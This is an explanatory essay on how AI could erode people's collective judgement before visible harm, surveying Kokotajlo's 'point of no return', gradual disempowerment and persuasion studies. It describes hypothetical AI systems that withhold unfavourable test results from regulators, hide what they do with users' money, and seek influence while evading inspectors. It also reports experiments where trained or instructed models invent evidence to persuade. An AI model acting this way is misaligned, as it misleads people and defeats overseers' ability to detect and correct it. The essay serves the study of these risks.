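# Loss of human judgement as an early point of no return with AI

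## What does it mean to pass a point of no return in judgement?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence think that people could lose control over AI without noticing or without minding. On this view, AI systems could weaken people's ability to recognise a problem with AI, or their wish to resist it, before they had caused material harm such as deaths, a seizure of power or an economic collapse. If people could not later recover that ability or wish, they would have passed a point of no return, after which they could no longer significantly change where AI development leads, whether or not harm was visible yet. The idea is related to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, but it concerns what people can recognise and want more than the roles they hold.

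The problem people would need to recognise is usually misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system removes every patient who misses a phone call. The list gets shorter, but nobody is treated sooner. Patients complain, and the hospital corrects the mistake within weeks. Researchers worry more about systems that are more capable than the people who check them. Rodriguez, introducing an interview she recorded in September 2025, wrote that nobody yet knew how to specify what values such systems will have.

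Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, interviewed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about how serious this risk is. Ord argued that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate, learn and work together, and that building something more intelligent would take away that advantage. He put the chance that humanity builds it this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at about 20%, or about 10% overall. He described such figures as his own subjective estimates and did not expect his evidence to compel others to accept them.

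Collective epistemics are the ways a society finds out what is true, including its press, science, courts, experts and everyday conversation. When a town's water makes people ill, a doctor may notice the cluster of cases, a laboratory may test the water, and a newspaper may print the result. No resident could have established the fact alone, and most will believe it because they trust the people who did. Deliberation is weighing reasons, alone or together, before deciding what to do. The town deliberates when its council hears the arguments for closing the well or treating the water, and then votes. Ord had both abilities in mind when he said that humanity's power has grown exponentially while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He was speaking on *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book of the same name. By wisdom he meant the ability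 to make good decisions about humanity's future, and he thought improving it would require people to think better together as well as individually.

### Kokotajlo's definition

The term "point of no return" has been used in discussions of AI risk since at least October 2020, when Kokotajlo (2020) used it in *The date of AI Takeover* for "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research organisation. He argued that this is the date that matters for career planning, and that it could come years before AI systems hold political power and order humans about. People around him were reasoning that a plan which takes ten years to produce results is worthless if AI takes over in eight. He agreed, but thought they were commonly making the mistake of counting to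 the later date.

He gave three examples. In one, a company has built an AI system with superhuman general abilities and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger, and those systems can only be opposed with another unaligned system. The AI takeover may take years, but it can no longer be prevented.

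In another example, many AI systems, none of them superhuman, have spread through the economy and are speeding up further progress. AI's abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making it safe. So much money now depends on AI that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI systems out of positions of power. People who care about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

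In the remaining example, about judgement, AI is not very capable yet, except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have "destroyed collective epistemology in the relevant places", and everything has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk from AI seriously. Governments and AI projects focus instead on the favourite topics of powerful ideological factions, which have better persuasion tools because they have more money and data. Kokotajlo added a variant in which the community working on AI risk has itself fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth.

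The phrase "in the relevant places" makes Kokotajlo's example less far-fetched. It would be enough for a few governments and AI companies to become impossible to persuade by argument, even if most citizens still reasoned about most subjects as well as ever.

Kokotajlo credited the underlying idea to Ord, who had stated it seven months earlier while explaining to Wiblin and colleagues his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. Ord counted as failures the cases in which the damage arrives later but people can no longer prevent it, as might happen with climate change. He recommended looking at when people can act instead of when the event occurs. With an asteroid, the critical time is the last date on which a programme to deflect it could succeed, or on which people could still begin to store enough food. On Ord's definition,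 the existential catastrophe happens on that date, because humanity loses its potential then, even though the deaths come later.

Orbital mechanics and engineering fix the last launch date in the asteroid example, so astronomers can calculate it and warn everyone as it approaches. But when people's own judgement is declining, as in the persuasion example, the decline also affects the people who would have to give the warning or listen to it. They might pass the date without anyone noticing.

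### Why the point could come before any harm

To prevent a harm from AI, somebody has to notice the problem. Enough people in the right positions then have to agree that it is real, want to stop it, and be able to. If any one of these conditions fails, prevention fails. A society could lose one of them while its economy grew and nobody got hurt. In Kokotajlo's story of the confined superhuman system, some people notice the danger and want to act, but they lack a technique and the time to persuade others. In his story of the AI-dependent economy, there is not enough political will to overcome those who profit. In the persuasion story, people cannot reach agreement, so the decision-makers never consider whether they want to act.

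Harm, or a narrow escape from it, might not bring people to their senses if AI had already damaged their judgement. They might explain it away, argue over whether it had happened, or shrug. Ord's estimate of existential risk depends partly on people responding to such events. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total risk for this century at about one in three if the world carried on mostly ignoring existential risks. He halved that figure because he thought humanity would probably respond, partly after near misses that made the power of the new technologies impossible to ignore. That is a reasonable expectation if people's judgement is still sound enough to understand the warnings and react.

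People could fail in two ways, and what anyone could do about it depends on which one occurs. In a loss of recognition, people can no longer tell that something is wrong. In a loss of will, they can see what is happening but no longer want to prevent it.

Loss of recognition could happen at a regulator that must approve every new AI model. The test results grow too long for its staff to read, so they ask the current model to summarise its successor's tests. The current model leaves out the results that would have led them to refuse approval. Journalists and academics who want to check the decision ask the same model and get the same account. The regulator approves the new model, although everyone involved is conscientious and would stop the release if they knew the facts.

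To illustrate loss of will, imagine that the summaries are accurate and show that a model already in use has been hiding from its users part of what it does with their money and messages. Newspapers print the finding, and polls show that most people believe it. But by then most voters depend on the model for work, advice and company, and a minister who proposes withdrawing it loses her seat. A leaked document would have rescued the first country, but it would not help the second, where everyone already knows about the finding.

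Someone who sees the danger and wants to stop it, but has no means of doing so, has lost power but still has their judgement. Failing to see the danger and not wanting to stop it can each make the other more likely. For example, people who do not want to give up a system have little reason to look for its faults.

Writers on AI risk have since put the point of no return in each of these places. *AI timelines and points of no return*, an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, describes a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory still turn powerful AI systems off but there is too little geopolitical will to do it. A commenter preferred to place it when a misaligned system escapes detection by even the most powerful people, or when they detect it but cannot respond. In a low-stakes case that the same commenter recalled, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it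 released GPT-5, but users' attachment to the old model led the company to bring it back for paying customers.

### Does such a point have a date?

A reader made an important criticism of Kokotajlo's post in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*. The reader agreed that the time to prevent an outcome comes before the outcome, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, because it depends on who is trying to intervene and with what. The reader gave the example of a 1 kg ball in free fall. Its speed grows by 9.8 metres per second every second, so its momentum after *t* seconds is 9.8*t* kg·m/s. If the only way to stop it is a net that can hold a momentum of up to *X*, the last moment to use the net is *t* = *X*/9.8 seconds. A net rated at 19.6 kg·m/s gives two seconds and one rated at 49 kg·m/s gives five, so we can't say when it becomes too late to stop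 the ball without knowing the net's strength.

The reader also argued that influence over AI is far messier than a falling ball, and that it is probably lost continuously, with no identifiable moment when everything went wrong. On this view, a pessimist should think that most of it is already gone. Some was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on alignment.

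Kokotajlo had conceded part of this in the original post, where he wrote that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun years ago and still be going on. The reader complained that he had treated this as an afterthought when it was the underlying reality. Kokotajlo agreed with the substance of the complaint. He replied that he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a "we", some group with a certain amount of influence, and that he measured the loss against the influence that group has now. Influence that people failed to use in 1960 therefore does not count, and the point of no return comes when the group loses most of the influence it still has. He also offered to label the single date as a simplified model if he revised the post.

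A single date for the point of no return is therefore a convenient simplification. Influence still shrinks well before the harm arrives, so anyone who plans to act when the harm becomes visible may be planning to act too late. The criticism also improves the idea, because anyone who uses it must now say whose influence they mean, over which decision and by what means. It is close to impossible to answer whether humanity has passed the point of no return, but people can investigate whether a particular regulator could still discover a reason to refuse a licence, and would still want to refuse it.

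Loss of will raises a further difficulty. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* pointed out that political will comes and goes, so it is odd to call its loss a point of no return. There might be none today and plenty after an economic shock that put a party hostile to AI in power. The essay's author replied that the term referred to a deeper condition, in which institutions have become so captive that no independent will to govern is left. That answer is coherent, but it makes the claim much harder to establish. Evidence that nobody currently wants to regulate AI would not be enough, because one would also have to show that the wish could not come back.

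### Three claims that people often run together

"AI is destroying our ability to think" can mean at least three things: that judgement is getting worse, that AI is causing the decline, or that the decline cannot be undone. Someone can accept one of these and doubt the others.

To show that judgement is getting worse, we have to compare how well people or institutions handle similar questions at different times. Ord's remark about faltering wisdom is a different claim, because he described wisdom that lags behind power. A society's wisdom can lag in this way while its judgement stays the same or even improves slowly, if its problems get harder more quickly.

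Showing that AI caused a loss of judgement means separating its effect from those of partisan politics, social media and everything else that was changing at the same time. Kokotajlo added a note to his post distinguishing points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. A society that had lost its judgement for reasons unrelated to AI would be just as badly placed to deal with misaligned AI, but restricting chatbots would not help it much.

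A decline in judgement is a point of no return only if it cannot be undone. Showing that requires evidence about recovery, such as what happens when people stop using a system, when a rival source contradicts it, or when a new generation grows up. In *Persuasion Tools*, a companion essay that he labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI to cause some deterioration of collective epistemics but "not a massive one", because defences would improve too. This is consistent with his listing ruined epistemics among the ways of passing the point of no return, because the list covered what could happen and the essay predicted what was likely to. Similarly, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions in an afternoon provides evidence about what AI can do to beliefs. Other studies are needed to show whether society as a whole reasons worse than it did, and whether those people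 could change their minds back.

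## How would the loss of judgement come about, step by step?

The argument needs six premises to get from today's chatbots and news feeds to a society that can no longer correct its mistakes about AI.

1. AI systems come to supply, filter or summarise most of the information and advice that people use.
2. These systems change what people believe, what they value or how they habitually think, in ways that make them less able to recognise a problem with AI or less willing to act on it.
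3. The changes are correlated, so that large numbers of people go wrong in the same way at the same time.
4. The institutions that might object, such as regulators, courts, universities and newspapers, depend on the same systems.
5. The people who still see the problem and want to stop it cannot prevail.
6. The resulting state sustains itself, so that people's judgement does not recover.

The first five premises describe a society whose judgement is poor. Only the sixth would make this a point of no return.

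Correlation matters because people normally catch each other's mistakes. If a thousand patients get a thousand different pieces of bad advice, a doctor or a friend who has heard something else can correct them. If they all get the same bad advice, and the doctor gets it too, nobody has a reason to doubt it.

An argument with this many steps is easy to overrate. Someone who thinks each of the six premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give all six together a probability of only about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

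### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI could change a whole culture without anyone planning it. The paper uses "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media. It treats ideas somewhat as biologists treat organisms, as variants that compete and spread at different rates. Some ideas, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through coercion.

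Until now every idea has needed people to remember it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues argued that this limited how harmful an idea could become. A belief that persuaded farmers to burn their seed corn would disappear along with the villages that held it, and neighbours with more sensible beliefs would take over the land. The limit was loose, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide. But even the worst regimes needed living people to run them, and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs.

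Earlier inventions such as the printing press changed how ideas spread, but a person still had to write the pamphlet, and other people had to like it enough to pass it on. AI can write the pamphlet, choose who sees it and summarise it for readers who never open it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), a work on cultural evolution, raises the possibility that as people depend more on AI, culture will come to be created, transmitted and selected through it.

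An idea could then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. Kulveit and colleagues saw an early case of this in Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material became part of the training data for later models. People could then bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this behaviour. But Sydney's rudeness made it easy to notice, and people might be slower to object to a charming character that spread in the same way.

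Ideas would also change faster, because AI could generate and test far more versions of a message than human writers can. Kulveit and colleagues expected this to produce more compelling conspiracy theories and more polarising political stories, and to displace customs that had taken centuries to develop. People would have less time to acquire cultural "antibodies", the researchers' term for the defences that a society learns from bad experience. Societies have slowly become more aware of the risks of spam emails and crude propaganda bots. They would have to learn about the risks of realistic fake videos and very appealing artificial partners while the technology kept changing.

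For an early loss of judgement, this speed probably matters more than the disappearance of the human host. The old limit only worked once an idea had ruined the community that held it, after much visible harm. As long as people vote and run governments, an idea affects what governments do only if some of those people believe it. Ideas that could survive without human hosts would matter more later, because a harmful idea could outlast the damage it did. This part of the account therefore supports the sixth premise, that the loss sustains itself, better than it supports the second.

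*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) uses the same account to explain why people might not object. Workers notice when they cannot find jobs, and citizens notice when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it, so a cultural change may never feel like a loss. Sahoo calls such a change "self-concealing". If this is right, it would explain a loss of will, since people would be content with what they had become. The claim is also hard to test, because we would expect the public to be content whether AI had reshaped its values or nothing was wrong. Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios of this kind in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

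### How companies and states could reinforce the change

Kulveit and colleagues argued that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can do harm as easily as good. Governments regulate companies and public opinion changes governments, which might keep all three in check, but companies can also influence policy and public opinion. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to do both. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI likewise have a reason to oppose regulation and win over the public, and the more workers they replace, the more money they have to do so. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

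Governments now need their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff public offices. In an interview for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, Kulveit compared future states run mostly by AI to oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes. If AI generated the revenue and did the policing, a government could safely ignore people who objected to it.

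The comparison with oil states has exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a government's financial independence from its voters, although Norway still needed Norwegians to work as police officers, judges and soldiers.

The obvious remedies could also backfire. If citizens asked the state to protect them from harmful AI-driven culture, the state would gain power over what they read and hear. If voters gained more control over the state instead, policy would depend more on beliefs that AI might already have changed. Kulveit and colleagues described this as shifting the burden from one system to another. Such shifts would make the fourth and fifth premises more likely to hold, because critics of one system usually look to another for help.

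Their argument shows that such reinforcement is possible, but not how strong it would be. Doctors and courts did eventually establish the harm smoking does, despite the tobacco industry's resistance, and many people quit. But this took decades and depended on a great many visible deaths. People would not have that kind of evidence if AI weakened their judgement before it did any material harm.

### Persuasion tools and stronger ideologies

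In his 2020 essay on persuasion tools, Kokotajlo was more concerned with how people would use AI to influence one another. His examples were software that political campaigns use to test their messages, the feeds through which people get their news, and chatbots retrained to promote an ideology. He also imagined a "coach" that would follow a conversation and advise its user on how to persuade the other person. He expected these tools to improve because AI can learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists relied on slow and unclear signs of success.

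Even small improvements could matter. Kokotajlo thought it would be a big deal if a tool helped a group's ideas replicate at a 10% higher rate. Suppose two messages start with the same number of copies, and one multiplies by 10% more than the other in each round of sharing. After 25 rounds, the faster one would have about eleven times as many copies (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). In practice audiences run out and rivals copy successful techniques, so the lead would be smaller.

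Kokotajlo expected ideologies, broadly understood, to use the tools on their own members to keep them loyal and on outsiders to recruit them. If every group had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But larger groups have more money and data to build better tools, and the tools improve as more people use them, so large groups would tend to grow larger. He thought this would probably leave fewer, more powerful ideologies, which would also split less often because the tools would standardise what their members believed.

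On this account, people would tend to share mistakes with their own group but not with other groups. That could still prevent action on AI if two hostile groups each dismissed the evidence the other accepted. But rivals also have a motive to expose each other's errors. Kokotajlo thought it possible but unlikely that the truth would win if every side had powerful software for making arguments, because this did not seem to have happened during two decades of widespread internet use. He offered no measurements to support that impression.

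He expected only a gradual and modest decline, but thought it mattered because it would make society worse at noticing and solving problems, including those of AI safety. He put a 5% chance on the issue being more important than alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and added that it "probably isn't". He recommended that someone investigate the idea more thoroughly.

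In 2021 Kokotajlo published a later forecast, covering the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander reviewed it in *Introducing AI 2027* and found it remarkably accurate overall, but he listed the predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda among the things that had not happened. Experiments on how far AI can change beliefs measure something different, since AI could be effective at this before many people choose to use it for propaganda.

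### When manipulation works better than reasoning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that manipulation could become common even if nobody set out to build tools for it, because AI would do far more for goals that are easy to measure than for goals that are hard to measure. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and use more of the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot work this way, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good.

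Christiano expected AI to widen this gap until human reasoning could no longer compete with manipulation that was constantly improving through trial and error. A police force that had to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Investors who wanted to do good with their money might end up surrounded by advisers who persuaded them they were doing good.

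For a while people would recognise such problems, choose better measures and restrict the worst abuses. Christiano thought this work would eventually become too complicated for people, and they would need AI to do it. For instance, an inspectorate might use AI to investigate the police, and judge the AI by how many cases it closed. The inspectors would then face the same problem as the police. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time, and well-informed people could legitimately disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. A country that slowed its use of AI would rapidly fall behind others economically and militarily, which would make it harder for critics to win the argument.

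The argument is weaker in areas where people eventually find out the truth. Someone who buys a bad car finds out within a few years and can warn others, so a manufacturer that relies on manipulation may lose its customers. But voters rarely find out what the losing candidate would have done. AI policy is more like the voter's case, especially if any harm arrives late.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win people over also makes them deceptive. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model, playing twenty different people, chose the message it preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages, and in one version also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

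The trained models generally won more often, but they also behaved worse in nine of ten comparisons (five kinds of harmful content for each of the two models). In the version with comments, the share of Qwen's output that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for social media posts and from 5.7% to 7.2% for campaign messages, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama, whose social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

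El and Zou showed people Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). So part of the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real people. The experiment supports Christiano's claim that deception can appear as a side effect of training for approval. But most of the messages contained no disinformation, the models were small, and El and Zou did not measure whether the falsehoods misled anyone. The experiment therefore does not show whether human reasoning would fail against AI persuasion.

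### With or without a hostile AI

Christiano's essay also describes a danger from AI systems that seek influence on purpose. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, so a system that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well. It would make itself useful, look harmless and give sensible recommendations so that more people consulted it. Inspectors could catch such a system only if they understood more than it did. Once it could outthink them, it could avoid detection and perhaps use the inspections to gain more influence.

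People could lose their judgement because a misaligned AI deliberately influences them, or because of ordinary incentives, without any hostile AI. The argument needs a different version of each premise in each case.

| Premise | Deliberate influence by a misaligned AI | Ordinary incentives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI supplies most information and advice | The AI may only need to advise the people who could stop it | This has to be true across much of society |
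| 2. AI changes beliefs, values or habits | A few false beliefs could be enough, above all that the system is safe | The changes have to affect how people think about AI, as well as what they buy or whom they vote for |
| 3. The changes are correlated | Copies of one system may all pursue the same goal | Competing companies and movements have to push people in similar directions |
| 4. Institutions depend on the same systems | Inspectors rely on the misaligned system or on others like it | Institutions adopt AI to save money and keep up with rivals |
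| 5. Critics cannot prevail | The AI can work against particular critics | Critics have less money and influence than those who profit from AI |
| 6. The state sustains itself | The AI protects its own position | Profits, habits and dependence have to hold the situation in place |

The deliberate version also assumes that developers build a system with such aims and fail to detect it in time. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such a system. He was concerned because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. He was somewhat reassured that developers train AI by gradually modifying systems that already work, which might keep a system aimed at the intended goal before it became clever enough to benefit from scheming. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear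 by default.

This added premise is the weakest part of the deliberate version. The system would have to influence people undetected while their judgement was still good, and a failed attempt would warn them. If it succeeded, the remaining steps would be more plausible than in the undirected version, because a capable system would be working to bring them about.

Ordinary incentives could bring about the first step without any plot, since it needs little more than for companies and their customers to keep pursuing what they already want. The later steps are harder to explain, because a company that wants attention has no particular reason to make people complacent about AI, and might hold their attention better by frightening them. AI companies do have a reason to encourage complacency, but they also compete with one another, and newspapers can sell stories about their failures. The third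 premise is therefore doubtful, unless the companies' shared interest in avoiding regulation outweighs their competing interests.

The sixth premise is weaker still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, or a temporary loss of control, is not enough. Ordinary incentives can change when a law, a price or a fashion changes, and nobody in this version is trying to keep the public's judgement poor. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a mechanism that could keep it poor without anyone intending to. AI models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, people become more confident in those beliefs, and the next models learn from these more confident people. This loop could entrench a false belief, but one would still have to show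 that people could not get out of it.

The two versions could also combine. Christiano expected the problems he described to interact, and a society whose judgement had declined through ordinary incentives would be worse at catching a system that deliberately sought influence. Even a temporary decline would then be enough if it lasted until such a system was too well established to remove.

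## How far can AI change what people believe?

The claim that AI changes people's beliefs is the easiest of the six premises to test. In a typical experiment, a participant rates a political statement from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), discusses it by text with an AI system that researchers have told to argue for it, and then rates it again. Other participants, chosen at random, either have no conversation or chat about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

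People can change their minds for good reasons, without any loss of judgement. For example, someone might come to support a new reservoir after learning how nearly the old one ran dry. Jones and Bergen (2024) called this rational persuasion in their research review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They used "manipulation" for influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, but doubted that anyone can always separate the two, because a persuader can mislead with carefully selected facts. We cannot tell from a rating on a scale which has happened, so to interpret a change in belief we also need to know whether the AI told people the truth.

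### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues in about 91,000 conversations. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by around 10 points. The paper counts 76,977 participants across three experiments, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000, presumably because many took part more than once.

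Part of this effect came from the conversation itself. GPT-4o moved people's views 41% further by discussing an issue with them than by writing them a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction in the United States, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and the format. Both studies found that tailoring arguments to the individual achieves little. In the British experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

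Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But the later training that shapes a model's behaviour could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that reply at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's resources.

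The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra claims were often less accurate. The researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims accurate, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, but that nearly 30% of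 its claims would be inaccurate.

The models probably made false claims because they made so many claims, not because false claims were more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. This is less worrying than if lies had worked best, but a company that trains a model to persuade may still make it less truthful without intending to. El and Zou saw something similar when they trained small models to win over an audience.

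### Settled and unsettled opinions

People's existing opinions limit how far a chatbot can move them. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for one of the main candidates in a national election. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew the AI would try to persuade them. In an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) reported that three rounds of messages raised support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by around 2–3 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

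The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots there moved people roughly 10 points towards the candidate they liked less. In Massachusetts, conversations about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also had effects of 10 points or more. People there presumably had less settled views on psychedelics than most Americans had on Trump before the experiment.

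Even the American effect is large by the standards of political campaigning. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes how people vote by less than one percentage point. But their figure measures votes, while the American one measures warmth towards a candidate, and someone can feel three points warmer towards a candidate and still vote against her. Few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote.

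Opinions about AI may be closer to the Massachusetts case. Hardly anyone has a long-held view on whether a particular new model is safe to release, and people cannot check the answer against their own experience. If unsettled opinions move more easily, AI could be unusually persuasive on this subject, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Better than expert humans, but mainly faster

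Governments and companies have long employed skilled persuaders, so AI might add little to what they can already do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI and several kinds of human persuader tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

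On ten British policy questions, AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It beat professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations, by 5.9 points. It also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the questions, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

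The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not significantly improve their results. The debaters had been writing about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and in messages of similar length.

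AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The researchers found no sign of a psychological technique that people cannot match, which is less alarming than an AI that can persuade anyone of anything. But the humans worked under conditions that do not suit all of them. They could not paste in prepared text, they were persuading strangers, and the canvassers could not use their voices or faces.

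The advantage extended to a small but real decision. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave about 7 pence more on average than a control group. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

But changing someone's opinion does not reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded some of them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. It found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on actions, and information, which had changed attitudes, did not explain the changes in behaviour. So a chatbot that makes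 people think better of AI regulation might not make them campaign for it, and people could lose the will to act while their stated opinions hardly changed.

Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations.

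### Does truth have an advantage?

Persuasive AI might help people collectively form more accurate beliefs if it worked better for true claims than for false ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so they might win out when anyone can produce arguments with almost no effort. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They cited the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier in support of the view that people are not gullible and can tell strong arguments from weak ones, which helps explain why mass persuasion is so difficult.

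Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI model then argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence, except in the experiment that tested an instruction to be accurate. Fact-checks classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to debunk it | False claims when promoting it |
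|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as effective at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it, and its normal safeguards made little difference. In these two experiments, people also thought the model promoting the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the model debunking it. One participant's confidence that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

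This is a problem for the hope that truth will win on its own merits, but it does not refute Mercier. People in all these experiments responded to what looked like evidence, much as he would expect, but they had no way to check it during a five to ten minute conversation. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Outside the laboratory, people can ask a friend, look something up or wait to see what happens, and these checks may protect them more than their ability to judge an argument on the spot.

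Debunking did have an advantage over promotion in other respects. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by less than 9 points, and promotion by Gemini had no clear effect. If people behave this way online, false beliefs might spread less than private opinions suggest.

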